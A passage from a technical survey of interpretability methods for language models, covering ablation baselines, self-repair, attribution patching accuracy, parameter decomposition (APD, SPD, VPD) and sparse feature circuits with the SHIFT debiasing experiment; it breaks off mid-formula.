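Besides zero and the activation's average (mean ablation), a baseline can come from other inputs. Resample ablation takes the value from an input picked at random. Counterfactual ablation takes it from a matched input that differs only in the detail under study, such as the same sentence with other names. Li and Janson add optimal ablation, which uses the constant that disturbs the model's predictions least:

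$$a^* = \arg\min_{c}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L\big(f(x;c),\, f(x)\big)\big].$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's normal prediction, $f(x;c)$ is its prediction with the activation fixed at $c$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. Since no formula gives $a^*$, it is estimated by gradient descent, starting from the activation's mean.

An invented example shows how much the choice of replacement value can matter. An activation is 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the other half, and a later unit computes $\text{ReLU}(a-4)$, so it outputs 0 or 6. The damage is the average squared error in that output. Replacing the activation with zero gives a damage of 18. Resampling also gives 18, because the output is right half the time and off by 6 otherwise. Using the mean, 5, makes the later unit output 1, for a damage of 13. The best constant is 7, which makes the unit output 3, for a damage of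 9.

None of these replacements gives the later unit any information about the input, so all of them delete the same information. Li and Janson conclude that the extra damage from the other methods comes from spoofing, in which the replacement value makes the network treat the input as a different input or puts the network in a confused state that never arose in training. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage than the best constant, because the damage from a random replacement is an average over constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member.

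They measured all of this on attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small, using the indirect object task. They also compared each measure's ranking of the components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which they consider the best earlier method when a good matched input exists.

| Baseline | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of damage under this baseline (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
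|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

By their argument, then, almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from spoofing.

This partly quantifies the off-distribution objection, that ablation puts a network in states it never reaches on real text. One response is to use only real activations, as resampling and counterfactual ablation do. These can still be inconsistent with the network's other activations, for example when one attention head carries the name from another sentence while the rest of the network carries the original name. Matched inputs reduce the inconsistency, but for many behaviours nobody knows how to construct them.

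Optimal ablation is another response, though its constant may itself be unnatural, as in the invented case, where the activation is never 7. The method also assigns no importance to a component that has the same value on every input, even if the model would fail without it. This is reasonable for studying what information the model uses about its input, but it would mislead someone who plans to delete the component.

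Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose measuring how far an ablation moves an activation. They take two matched prompts, one true statement and one false, and place any replacement value on a scale where $+1$ is the activation's normal value, 0 is the midpoint and $-1$ is its value on the other prompt. If a neuron is 4 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, setting it to zero puts it at $-1.67$. The ablation then removes the neuron's signal that the statement is true and also adds a stronger signal of falsehood than the false statement produces. Staying between $+1$ and $-1$ keeps that one activation within its natural range, but requires a matched prompt.

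A gradient taken at the actual activation is in-distribution, but using it to predict the effect of removing the activation means extrapolating to a point where the network's behaviour hasn't been checked. Integrated gradients uses gradients at points between the baseline and the actual activation, but these blends may be as unnatural as any ablation. For explaining one output, a counterfactual baseline seems the best choice when one exists, because it also makes the comparison explicit.

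### Redundancy and self-repair

Even exact ablation fails when parts can replace each other, as in the earlier example of $y = \max(a, b)$ with $a = b = 5$. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, express what the separate tests leave out as an interaction, the effect of removing both parts minus the two separate effects:

$$I_{ab} = \Delta_{ab} - \Delta_a - \Delta_b = 5 - 0 - 0 = 5 .$$

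Integrated gradients does not recover it either. At an exact tie the gradient is undefined, and if $b$ is 4.9 the method gives all 5 to $a$ and nothing to $b$. The Shapley value, which averages a part's effect over every order of adding the parts, would give 2.55 to $a$ and 2.45 to $b$. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case with a minimum and consider the choice between such answers partly subjective. The Shapley value also takes far too much computation to calculate exactly for thousands of parts.

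Gong and colleagues prove that the problem doesn't depend on a particular formula. Suppose $y = \max(a,b)$ with $a = 5$ and $b = 4$, and the network also contains an unconnected activation $c = 4$. Both $b$ and $c$ have an activation of 4, a gradient of 0 and an ablation effect of 0, so any score computed from these three numbers must be the same for both. But once $a$ is ablated, ablating $b$ lowers $y$ from 4 to 0, while ablating $c$ still has no effect.

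Removing part of a language model can have little effect because other parts compensate. In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads do much of the copying of the correct name in the indirect object task. The model normally gives the correct name a logit 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three together with the eight does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

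Researchers call this self-repair, and it occurs in more than one task. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and could have explained the robustness. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports self-repair of single heads across ordinary pretraining text, though it is incomplete and varies a good deal. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text are removed one by one from Pythia-410M, the backup response grows, while the heads that normally suppress copying have less and less influence.

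That last detail suggests an explanation without any emergency mechanism, which Ahmad and colleagues tested. Their models judged statements true or false, and one or two neurons in each of four models carried slightly more than half of the total effect. The team changed the signal in these core neurons by graded amounts $\lambda$ and measured the contribution $E$ of parts further on. Within the natural range, it was close to a straight line:

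$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda .$$

If own is 1 and $\gamma$ is $-2$, the part contributes $-1$ in the normal run, where $\lambda = 1$, and $+1$ once the core signal is gone. The part responds to the core by the same rule throughout, although it looks like a backup that has switched on. Of 81 parts that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the core. The researchers picked these 81 parts for having weights that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for other parts. They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small's name-copying task, where seven of the ten heads they could test fit the line, and all seven opposed the signal.

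If this is the usual mechanism, single ablations reveal more than the $\max$ example suggests, because a part that opposes the core has a measurable negative effect in the intact model. A researcher would notice this effect, but would probably label the part as harmful to the answer without realising that it reduces the damage when the core is removed.

To find backups more directly, Gong and colleagues ablate each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads already removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. In GPT-2 Small, a documented backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed three other heads, chosen to do similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, worse than chance. The method therefore requires knowing which main heads to remove. Searching without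 that knowledge takes a lot of compute, since GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and larger groups add many more combinations. Learned masks, which remove many parts at once by varying amounts, are another way to look for such combinations.

### Cost and measured accuracy

The table gives the approximate compute needed to score $N$ activations on one pair of prompts in a model with $L$ layers. The number of steps, $S$, is often about 10 for language models.

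| Method | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Ablating or patching each activation | $N$ forward passes |
| Ablating every pair | $N^2/2$ forward passes |
| Attribution patching or RelP | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Attribution patching, corrected for saturation and cancellation | up to 4 forward, $L+1$ backward |
| Integrated gradients, moving all activations together | $S$ forward, $S$ backward |
| Ablating each activation with and without a known main group | $2N$ forward passes |

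Optimal ablation adds a training run to find the constants, but researchers can reuse them across prompts from the same task.

Researchers test the accuracy of the fast estimates by comparing them with the results of actually patching one component at a time, so even a perfect match would leave backups undetected. Early results were poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that attribution patching explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects of connections between components, and overstated those effects by about a factor of two. It also reports that the estimates were still useful for identifying the relevant connections, which takes less precision than measuring their effects.

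Zhang and Wang tested 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the combination. One head in GPT-2 Small ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect more than fourfold. Adding a term for the network's curvature usually helped. In the name-copying task, it cut GPT-2's error from 18% to 12%, and to 3% when they split the change into five steps. On Pythia-410M, the single-step correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%. Each correction also needs a forward pass and two backward passes for every head, while patching that head directly takes one forward pass and leaves no error. Their diagnosis of where the errors arise therefore seems more useful than their correction.

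An estimator that works on one model may not work on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two kinds of patching in $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that controls robots, and found a correlation of 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero. For changes to the direction in an instruction, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any change, but the true effect was negative.

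Exact measurements on a small sample can reveal and partly correct such problems. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt the errors of many components have the same sign. They patch a small, varied sample exactly, take the median error, and shift all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. They use the remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, 256 exact measurements per layer left an error of about 1% of the summed effects. This error was 17% to 26% smaller than when they used the same computing time only to measure the components with the largest estimates. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the error was 14% to 18% smaller.

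The team also applied corrections learned on one set of prompts to another set. This reduced the error in estimated average effects by 75% to 79% in two models on a fact-completion task, but increased the error by 52% in one of them on the name-copying task.

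## Causal importance learned together with the parts

The methods described so far start from parts already chosen, such as neurons or attention heads, and estimate how much each one matters. Parameter decomposition instead learns the parts and their causal importance in the same training run. A weight matrix can be split into pieces in infinitely many ways, and the choice of split affects how many pieces each input needs.

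Suppose the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, receives only multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1). If one piece copies the first number and another copies the second, every input needs both pieces. If instead one piece handles the direction (1, 1) and the other handles (1, −1), each input needs only one piece, because the other has an activation of zero. Both splits add up to the same matrix, so the weights alone give no reason to prefer either. A penalty on the number of important pieces favours the second split, whose pieces match the directions of the inputs.

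### From attributions to learned importance

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced the first version of the method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD treats all the weights of a network as one long vector and writes it as a sum of component vectors, each with as many entries as the original. For example, the weights that store the fact that the sky is blue may be scattered over several layers, but the researchers expect them to form a single component vector, which the network needs only for inputs that involve this fact.

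At each training step, APD runs the network on a batch of inputs and uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the outputs. It keeps the components with the largest estimates, an average of $k$ per input, and runs the network again with only their sum as its weights. One loss penalises the difference between the two outputs, and a second makes the components add up to the original weights. A third pushes each component's matrices towards low rank, because otherwise one component could be a copy of the whole network.

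APD recovered, with small errors, the known mechanisms of three toy networks. One was the superposition network of Elhage and colleagues, and the other two had fewer neurons than nonlinear functions to compute. Apollo Research (2025), in a summary also titled *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, acknowledges that these results took a lot of tuning and that some components still mixed several mechanisms, probably because of the fixed $k$.

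*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD) addressed three weaknesses of APD in June 2025:

- **Memory.** Every APD component is as large as the network. SPD uses rank-one pieces of single matrices, so a piece of a 768×768 matrix takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824.
- **The choice of $k$.** APD works only with a narrow range of values, and for a real network nobody knows in advance how many mechanisms an input needs.
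- **Gradients.** Gradient estimates can be badly wrong, for example when attention is saturated.

SPD replaces both $k$ and the gradient estimates with causal importance $g$, defined by how much of a piece one can remove without changing the output. Each piece has a very small network that predicts its $g$. During training, SPD multiplies each piece by a random number between $g$ and 1 and penalises any change in the output. The multiplier is therefore always 1 when $g = 1$, and can be anything from 0 to 1 when $g = 0$. A separate penalty pushes every $g$ towards zero, so $g$ should stay high only where removing the piece would change the output.

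SPD recovered the mechanisms in all of APD's toy networks and in two harder ones where APD had failed in practice. But its predictors were too simple for language, because each received only one number, its own piece's response to the current token. The linking-verb piece 1.attn.q:308, discussed earlier, responds strongly to "is" in both "there is a risk" and "the challenge is enormous", but matters only in the first. A predictor given only the strength of the response could not reliably tell these cases apart.

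### Small transformers

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (November 2025), Christensen and Smith added a small attention network so that the importance predicted for one token could depend on the other tokens. In their example, "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more for what comes next, but a predictor that looks at each token separately may have to give both the same importance.

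They first decomposed a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks. It was trained on sequences of random tokens in which a special token appears twice, the second time at the end, and the transformer has to repeat the token that followed the special token the first time. To do this, the first layer has to add the information that this token follows the special token at the token's position. The second layer then uses this information at the final position to find the token and copy it.

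SPD found a single piece in five of the six matrices it decomposed, and these pieces were important mostly at the positions where the two-step solution requires them. The sixth, the second layer's value matrix, had 11 pieces, about five of which were important at once. Christensen and Smith think the model needs several rank-one pieces for this one job because it has to distinguish the copied token from the other tokens in a vocabulary of 128, which takes more than one direction.

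They also decomposed GPT-2 Small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. They found 96 important pieces. Three of these, in the first MLP block, responded to "obe", "Bryant" and "Woods". Removing the corresponding directions from the original model made it less likely to name the athlete's sport and left unrelated examples largely unaffected.

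Such a small dataset leaves most of the network's weights unused, and training can turn the spare pieces into a new circuit absent from the original model. Christensen and Smith tried to discourage this by replacing only a random subset of layers at a time, so the pieces had to work alongside original weights. They describe their evidence as mainly qualitative and limited to small models.

### How VPD works

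Bushnaq and colleagues applied adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) to all 24 weight matrices in the layers of their 67-million-parameter language model. Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, released the work on May 5, 2026. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* gives the example of a model that stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France. On prompts that don't need this fact, removing the pieces that store it should not change the model's behavior.

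VPD keeps the original weights fixed and trains the vectors $U_c$ and $V_c$ in the sum introduced earlier, $W = \sum_c U_cV_c^\top + \Delta$.

A separate transformer predicts $g$ for all the pieces together. At every token position, it receives the vectors entering all 24 matrices (27,648 numbers) and produces 38,912 importance values between 0 and 1. Unlike the language model, it can use later tokens. This makes sense because a piece of a value matrix may matter at one token only if a later token attends to that token. The dimensions in the paper imply that this predictor has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model.

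VPD then draws a mask for each piece:

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1.$$

For example, if $g_c = 0.2$ and $r_c = 0.5$, the mask is 0.6. If $g_c = 1$, the mask is always 1. The language model runs again with the masked weights

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,U_cV_c^\top + m_\Delta\Delta,$$

which can differ at every token position. The remainder $\Delta$ always has an importance of 0, so the model should work without it.

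Half of the training signal comes from random values of $r$, as in SPD. The other half comes from values that an optimiser adjusts to damage the output as much as possible. This adversarial search is VPD's main addition, and it helps because random masks can easily miss a harmful combination. Suppose 100 pieces all have $g = 0$, and that 50 of them each add 0.1 to a logit while the other 50 each subtract 0.1. Random masks typically change the logit by only about 0.3, because the changes largely cancel. Keeping the first 50 and removing the rest changes it by 5. For a decomposition trained without the adversarial search, an optimiser could later find masks that made the model's output worse than random.

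VPD minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises | What it enforces | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence from the original output under harmful masks | Unimportant pieces are removable even in bad combinations | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | KL divergence from the original output under random masks | Unimportant pieces are removable in typical combinations | 0.5 |
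| Importance minimality | The sum of $g^p$ over all pieces | Each input needs few pieces | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | A piece's importance, multiplied by a factor that grows with how often it is important | Unrelated mechanisms go into separate pieces | 0.0001 |
| Remainder size | The mean squared entry of $\Delta$ | The pieces add up to the original weights | $10^7$ |

The weights look so different partly because the losses have very different scales.

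The exponent $p$ in the importance loss falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the sum at $p = 2$, but about 0.4 at $p = 0.4$. Training is easier with the higher exponent, but the lower one pushes small values to zero.

The frequency loss is needed because the importance loss can be the same for one general-purpose piece as for two specialised ones. One piece that is important on 1,000 tokens adds as much to the importance loss as two that are each important on 500. The frequency loss is proportional to $s\log_2(1+s)$, where $s$ is the number of tokens on which a piece is fully important. This expression is about 9,970 for the single piece and 8,970 for the two together, so splitting slightly lowers the loss. If both new pieces were important on all 1,000 tokens, splitting would double both losses.

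Because of these penalties, a piece with $g = 0$ may still have a small effect. With the weights in the table, a piece that is important on 1,000 of the 32,768 token positions in a batch adds about 0.0012 to the loss for each of those positions. If removing the piece increases the KL divergence by less than roughly that amount, training can reduce the total loss by setting $g$ to zero. The cutoff depends on the researchers' choice of these penalty weights as well as on the model.

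The decomposition took 400,000 steps and 13 billion tokens of text, about a quarter of what the team used to train the language model.

### Why unimportant pieces must be removable in any combination

Bushnaq and colleagues show that it is not enough to remove all the unimportant components at once and check that the output stays the same. In their counterexample, each input in the training data has an invented component that reproduces the original output on that input by itself. This component has an importance of 1 on that input and 0 on all others. One more component, equal to the original weights minus all the invented ones, makes the components sum to the original weights and has an importance of 0 everywhere.

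This decomposition is a lookup table. It adds up to the original weights, needs one component per input and gives perfect outputs, but someone could build it without examining the network's weights in any detail. It wouldn't explain how the network computes anything or work on new inputs.

A network with a single weight shows how the stricter rule excludes the lookup table. Suppose the network computes $y = 3x$ and has 1,000 nonzero training inputs. The lookup table can have 1,000 components that each equal 3, plus one component of −2,997 so that they all sum to 3. On each input, the component assigned to that input gives the correct answer by itself. But if a mask restores half of another input's component, the weight becomes 4.5 and the output is 50% too large. The other components are therefore not removable, and the rule doesn't allow them an importance of 0. A single component of 3,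 important on every input, satisfies the rule.

The rule also lets researchers combine explanations of separate inputs. Suppose one input needs pieces 1 and 2, and another needs pieces 2 and 3. A model with all three pieces should give the right output on both inputs, because adding an unimportant piece doesn't make the output wrong. With the lookup table, combining the components for two inputs would corrupt the output on both.

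### Cancelling pieces and redundant pieces

This rule marks both parts as important when two parts cancel, but only one when they are redundant. The table compares the possible importance values for two parts, A and B. In the cancelling case, the output is $5m_A - 5m_B$, which is 0 in the original model. In the redundant case, it is $\max(5m_A, 5m_B)$, which is 5. The last two columns give the largest error that the allowed masks can cause.

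| $g_A$ | $g_B$ | Sum of importance | Largest error, cancelling | Largest error, redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If the pieces cancel, only $g_A = g_B = 1$ prevents errors. If they are redundant, three of the four choices prevent them, but marking both pieces as important adds more to the penalty than marking one. Setting both to 0.5 fails because both masks can then fall to 0.5, which lowers the output to 2.5.

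When pieces are redundant, two answers can be equally good, so two training runs could label different pieces as important without either being wrong. An importance of 0 means that the model can do without a piece as long as the important pieces stay in place.

### Multiplying activation by importance

Bushnaq and colleagues report a piece's activation and importance separately when they describe what it responds to. They multiply the two when they compute attributions, which estimate how strongly one piece influences another on a particular prompt.

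The piece from the earlier example, with $V = (1,1)$ and $U = (2,0)$, has an activation of $\|U\|\,(V\cdot\varphi) = 2 \times 4 = 8$ when the incoming vector $\varphi$ is $(3,1)$. With $g = 1$, the weighted activation is $8 \times 1 = 8$. With $g = 0.25$ it is 2, and with $g = 0$ it is 0. These are the lengths of the vectors $(8,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,0)$ that the piece adds to the matrix's output when $g$ is its mask.

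The team leaves the factor $\|U\|$ out of attributions, so the three products are 4, 1 and 0. This doesn't change the piece's estimated influence on a later piece, because an attribution also multiplies by a gradient, and the gradient with respect to $V\cdot\varphi$ is larger by the same factor.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) calls $g\,(V\cdot\varphi)$ the piece's "contribution". This is its contribution to the output of one matrix, which can be very different from its contribution to one of the model's output logits.

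Multiplying by $g$ filters out activations that the output doesn't need, but the product keeps the size and sign of the activation, so it doesn't measure causal effect either. In the earlier example with $y = \text{ReLU}(h_1 - 12) + 4h_2$, suppose a mask scales $h_1$. When $h_1 = 10$, the mask makes no difference, so $g = 0$ and the product is correctly zero. When $h_1 = 15$, even a small reduction changes the output, so $g = 1$ and the product is 15, but removing $h_1$ entirely lowers $y$ by only 3. The sign can also be misleading. If the coefficient of $h_2$ were −4, $h_2 = 2$ would still have a product of $+2$, although it lowers the output by 8. In an attribution, the gradient gives the direction of the influence, though gradient estimates can be wrong.

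### Reconstruction and sparsity

Of the 38,912 pieces, 9,972 remained alive, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. On average, 205 pieces were important at each token position, or between eight and nine per matrix. The last layer had 92 of these and the second layer only 19.

Bushnaq and colleagues measured the model's loss on held-out text with different masks. The last column of the table gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

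| Weights used | Cross-entropy loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with $g > 0$, kept whole | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Every piece multiplied by its $g$ | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with $g > 0.5$, kept whole | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Using $g$ as the mask raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.99, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token from about one in fifteen to one in twenty. The increase seems modest given how few pieces remain. But the model had reached a loss of 2.99 less than a tenth of the way through training, so the decomposition misses a good deal of what the model learned later.

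The team could have lowered the 2.99 by training directly with $g$ as the mask, as Christensen and Smith did alongside their random masks. The team chose not to because training can make that one mask work almost perfectly even if the pieces don't match the model's own computation. This is harder to do with random and adversarial masks.

The researchers also compared VPD with transcoders, replacing all four MLP blocks at once. With each method's usual training, VPD had a lower loss for the same number of active parts. This comparison somewhat favoured VPD, which trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train on the output of each block. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, the best of them did better than VPD, provided the test matched their training.

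The transcoders' advantage over VPD disappeared when the test conditions changed. Transcoders trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when tested on such activations, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 when each one received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in all the conditions tested, which suggests that its pieces depend less on compensating for one another's errors.

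### Does a larger decomposition find more pieces?

When researchers enlarge a sparse dictionary, a broad feature often splits into several narrower ones. This feature splitting makes the number of features depend on the size of the dictionary. VPD should resist it for the same reason it rejects the lookup table. Suppose one piece handles all the months, and training replaces it with twelve similar pieces, one for each month. On "May", masks could restore the other eleven and make the output too large, so those eleven would need high importance values too, and the penalties would rise.

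To test this, the team trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of pieces. The number of live pieces stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and reconstruction and sparsity remained about the same. These counts are below 9,972 because they include only pieces active at least once per million tokens. In transcoders, the number of live features grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size, from about 4,000 to 32,000.

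The team then compared the output directions of parts from small and large decompositions. In the smaller per-layer transcoders, 57.0% of features had more than one close match in the larger version, which is a sign of splitting. Only 2.7% of VPD parts did. This result is weaker evidence than the count, because VPD parts from different runs have fairly low similarity overall, so many may lack multiple close matches because they have none.

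The pieces also vary between runs of the same size that differ only in random seed. The average similarity between each piece and its best match was 0.48 for the $U$ vectors and 0.52 for the $V$ vectors, where 1 means identical directions. For whole rank-one pieces it was 0.28. Before training, these values were 0.13, 0.13 and 0.01. Transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.61 to 0.81, but those trained on the model's final output reached only 0.35 to 0.44.

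VPD thus finds about the same number of pieces in each run, but not reliably the same ones. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions, as we would expect from the example of redundant pieces. Incomplete training could also explain some of the variation. Until researchers can separate these causes, a claim about a particular piece is more convincing if a similar piece appears in another run.

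### Scale, prediction errors and merged mechanisms

The 67-million-parameter model is much smaller than current language models, and there is some evidence that VPD doesn't scale easily. Cao and colleagues applied it to one matrix in each of three larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters. They tested whether the inputs on which a piece was important had anything recognisable in common. The score expected by chance was 0.20, and VPD scored 0.37 in GPT-2 Small, 0.20 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.22 in Qwen-3-8B.

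They attribute the poor results to the matrix's distance from the final output, since the training signal has to pass back through all the later layers. Adding a loss on the matrix's own output raised the scores slightly, to 0.25 in Gemma and 0.24 in Qwen. The tests may also have disadvantaged VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues report that several settings need extensive tuning for each new model, and they trained on more than six times as much text as these tests used.

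Cao and colleagues' own method scored 0.62 in Gemma and 0.57 in Qwen, but it uses $g$ differently. It pairs every piece with a dictionary feature and sets $g$ to 1 when the feature is active and to 0 otherwise. It then trains the selected pieces to reproduce the matrix's output. Cao and colleagues left out the requirements that the pieces add up to the original weights and that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, because these had mixed or negative effects in their experiments. Their $g$ therefore indicates that a feature is present, not that the model's output needs the piece. The method's scores are higher partly because it solves an easier problem.

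Even in the small model, $g$ is a prediction that can be wrong. If it is too high, the explanation includes an unnecessary piece. If it is too low, the explanation omits a piece that matters, which is worse, and longer searches for harmful masks still find such errors. The predictor also treats importance as nearly yes-or-no, so a piece with a value of 0.5 doesn't necessarily have half the effect of one with a value of 1. Bushnaq and colleagues would like to use a scale that ranks pieces by how much accuracy each adds instead.

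The restriction to rank-one pieces causes a different problem, because two mechanisms can fit into the same piece. Suppose that one mechanism responds to the direction $V_A$, another responds to $V_B$, and both write to the same direction $U$. Then

$$UV_A^\top + UV_B^\top = U(V_A+V_B)^\top,$$

which is still a rank-one matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a theoretical network with 64 small circuits that could merge into eight pieces in this way. The frequency loss works against merging, but it apparently didn't prevent the double-purpose pieces mentioned earlier. Since their two purposes seemed to go with activations of opposite sign, the activation can help to separate them where $g$ can't.

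A single mechanism can also need several pieces, as in Christensen and Smith's copying example. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore developed a way to group pieces that tend to be important together. The method currently compares importance only at the same token position, so it can miss mechanisms whose parts act on different tokens.

The quality of the decomposition also varies between layers. The second layer has only 848 live pieces, while the others have between 1,943 and 3,709, and the pieces in its MLP block seem to interact unusually often. The team suspects that this layer's decomposition went partly wrong. The linking-verb piece 1.attn.q:308 comes from the same layer's attention block, so it is especially worth checking whether that piece reappears in other runs.

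## Dictionary features and contributions

VPD learns its subcomponents and their importance together. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders usually train a dictionary to reconstruct activations first, and then estimate how much each feature affects an output. A smaller group of methods uses these effects during training to shape what the dictionary learns. This matters because estimating effects afterwards can only pick out features the dictionary already contains. It can't reveal a gender feature, for example, if the dictionary didn't learn one.

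### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) weighted the features of dictionaries they had already trained. These dictionaries were autoencoders with 32,768 features each, trained on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model.

If a reconstruction replaced the activation vector, any effects measured afterwards would describe an altered model. Marks and colleagues avoid this by adding the reconstruction error back:

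$$h = \sum_i z_i d_i + b + \varepsilon .$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its decoder column, $b$ is a fixed vector, and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error. The sum equals $h$ exactly, so replacing $h$ with it doesn't change the model's output. The error is treated as one more subcomponent, and its effect is estimated too. The errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. If an error has a large effect, the dictionary doesn't describe something that matters at that point in the model.

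To measure effects, they use pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a number $m$ computed from the output, here $\log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$. The indirect effect of an activation $a$ is

$$\text{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \text{ with } a \text{ set to } a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $a_{\text{patch}}$ is its value on the other input. This is the patching effect from earlier with the sign reversed. Suppose $m$ is $-2$ on "The teacher" and rises to $-0.5$ when a feature takes its value from "The teachers". The feature's indirect effect is then 1.5. When there is no second input, they set the activation to zero instead.

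To estimate these effects for all the features, the team tried attribution patching and integrated gradients with ten steps. Attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream, so they chose integrated gradients. They kept the features and errors whose estimated effects exceeded a threshold, then estimated the connections between them in a similar way. They called the result a sparse feature circuit.

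The team tested these circuits on subject-verb agreement, including sentences where other words separate the subject from its verb. They replaced everything outside a circuit $C$ with its average value and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{model}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the result with everything averaged. Fewer than 100 features and errors accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

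Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours features, because each error is a whole vector and can carry much more information than one neuron. Removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model, though removing the attention and MLP errors did less damage. The small circuits therefore relied partly on information that the dictionaries hadn't captured. The test also began at layer 2, because earlier layers mostly handle specific tokens, which may differ between the sentences used to find a circuit and those used to test it.

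Features with larger effects also seemed easier for people to understand. On a 0–100 scale, human raters gave randomly chosen features an average interpretability score of 52.8, compared with 62.3 for the 30 features with the largest effects on one agreement task and 81.5 for the top 30 on a task with biographies. Neurons scored between 30 and 36 whether or not they were selected by effect.

### Removing an unwanted cue with SHIFT

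The biographies came from an experiment that put the circuits to practical use. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. Standard remedies need some examples that break this pattern, such as male nurses, and the team wanted a method that didn't need such examples.

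Their method, SHIFT, begins by finding the circuit that explains the classifier's accuracy. The circuit contained 67 features. The researchers inspected each feature by looking at the passages that activated it most and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, such as one that responds to female-related words in women's biographies and promotes "husband" and "née". They set all 55 to zero and, in a second version, also retrained the classifier on the original biased data.

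They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. An accuracy of about 50% in predicting gender means the classifier's answers no longer reveal it.

| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
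| 55 features removed, chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Without labels to separate gender from profession, the researchers' judgements worked as well on average as choosing features with gender labels. The team could not run SHIFT on neurons because almost none of the important neurons made sense to them. These results are good evidence that effect-weighted features can support a correct decision about what to remove, but the case was fairly easy because the model was small and most people would recognise the cue immediately.

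### Later changes to SHIFT and feature circuits

Later researchers turned SHIFT into a test of the dictionaries themselves. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They score a dictionary by how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}},$$

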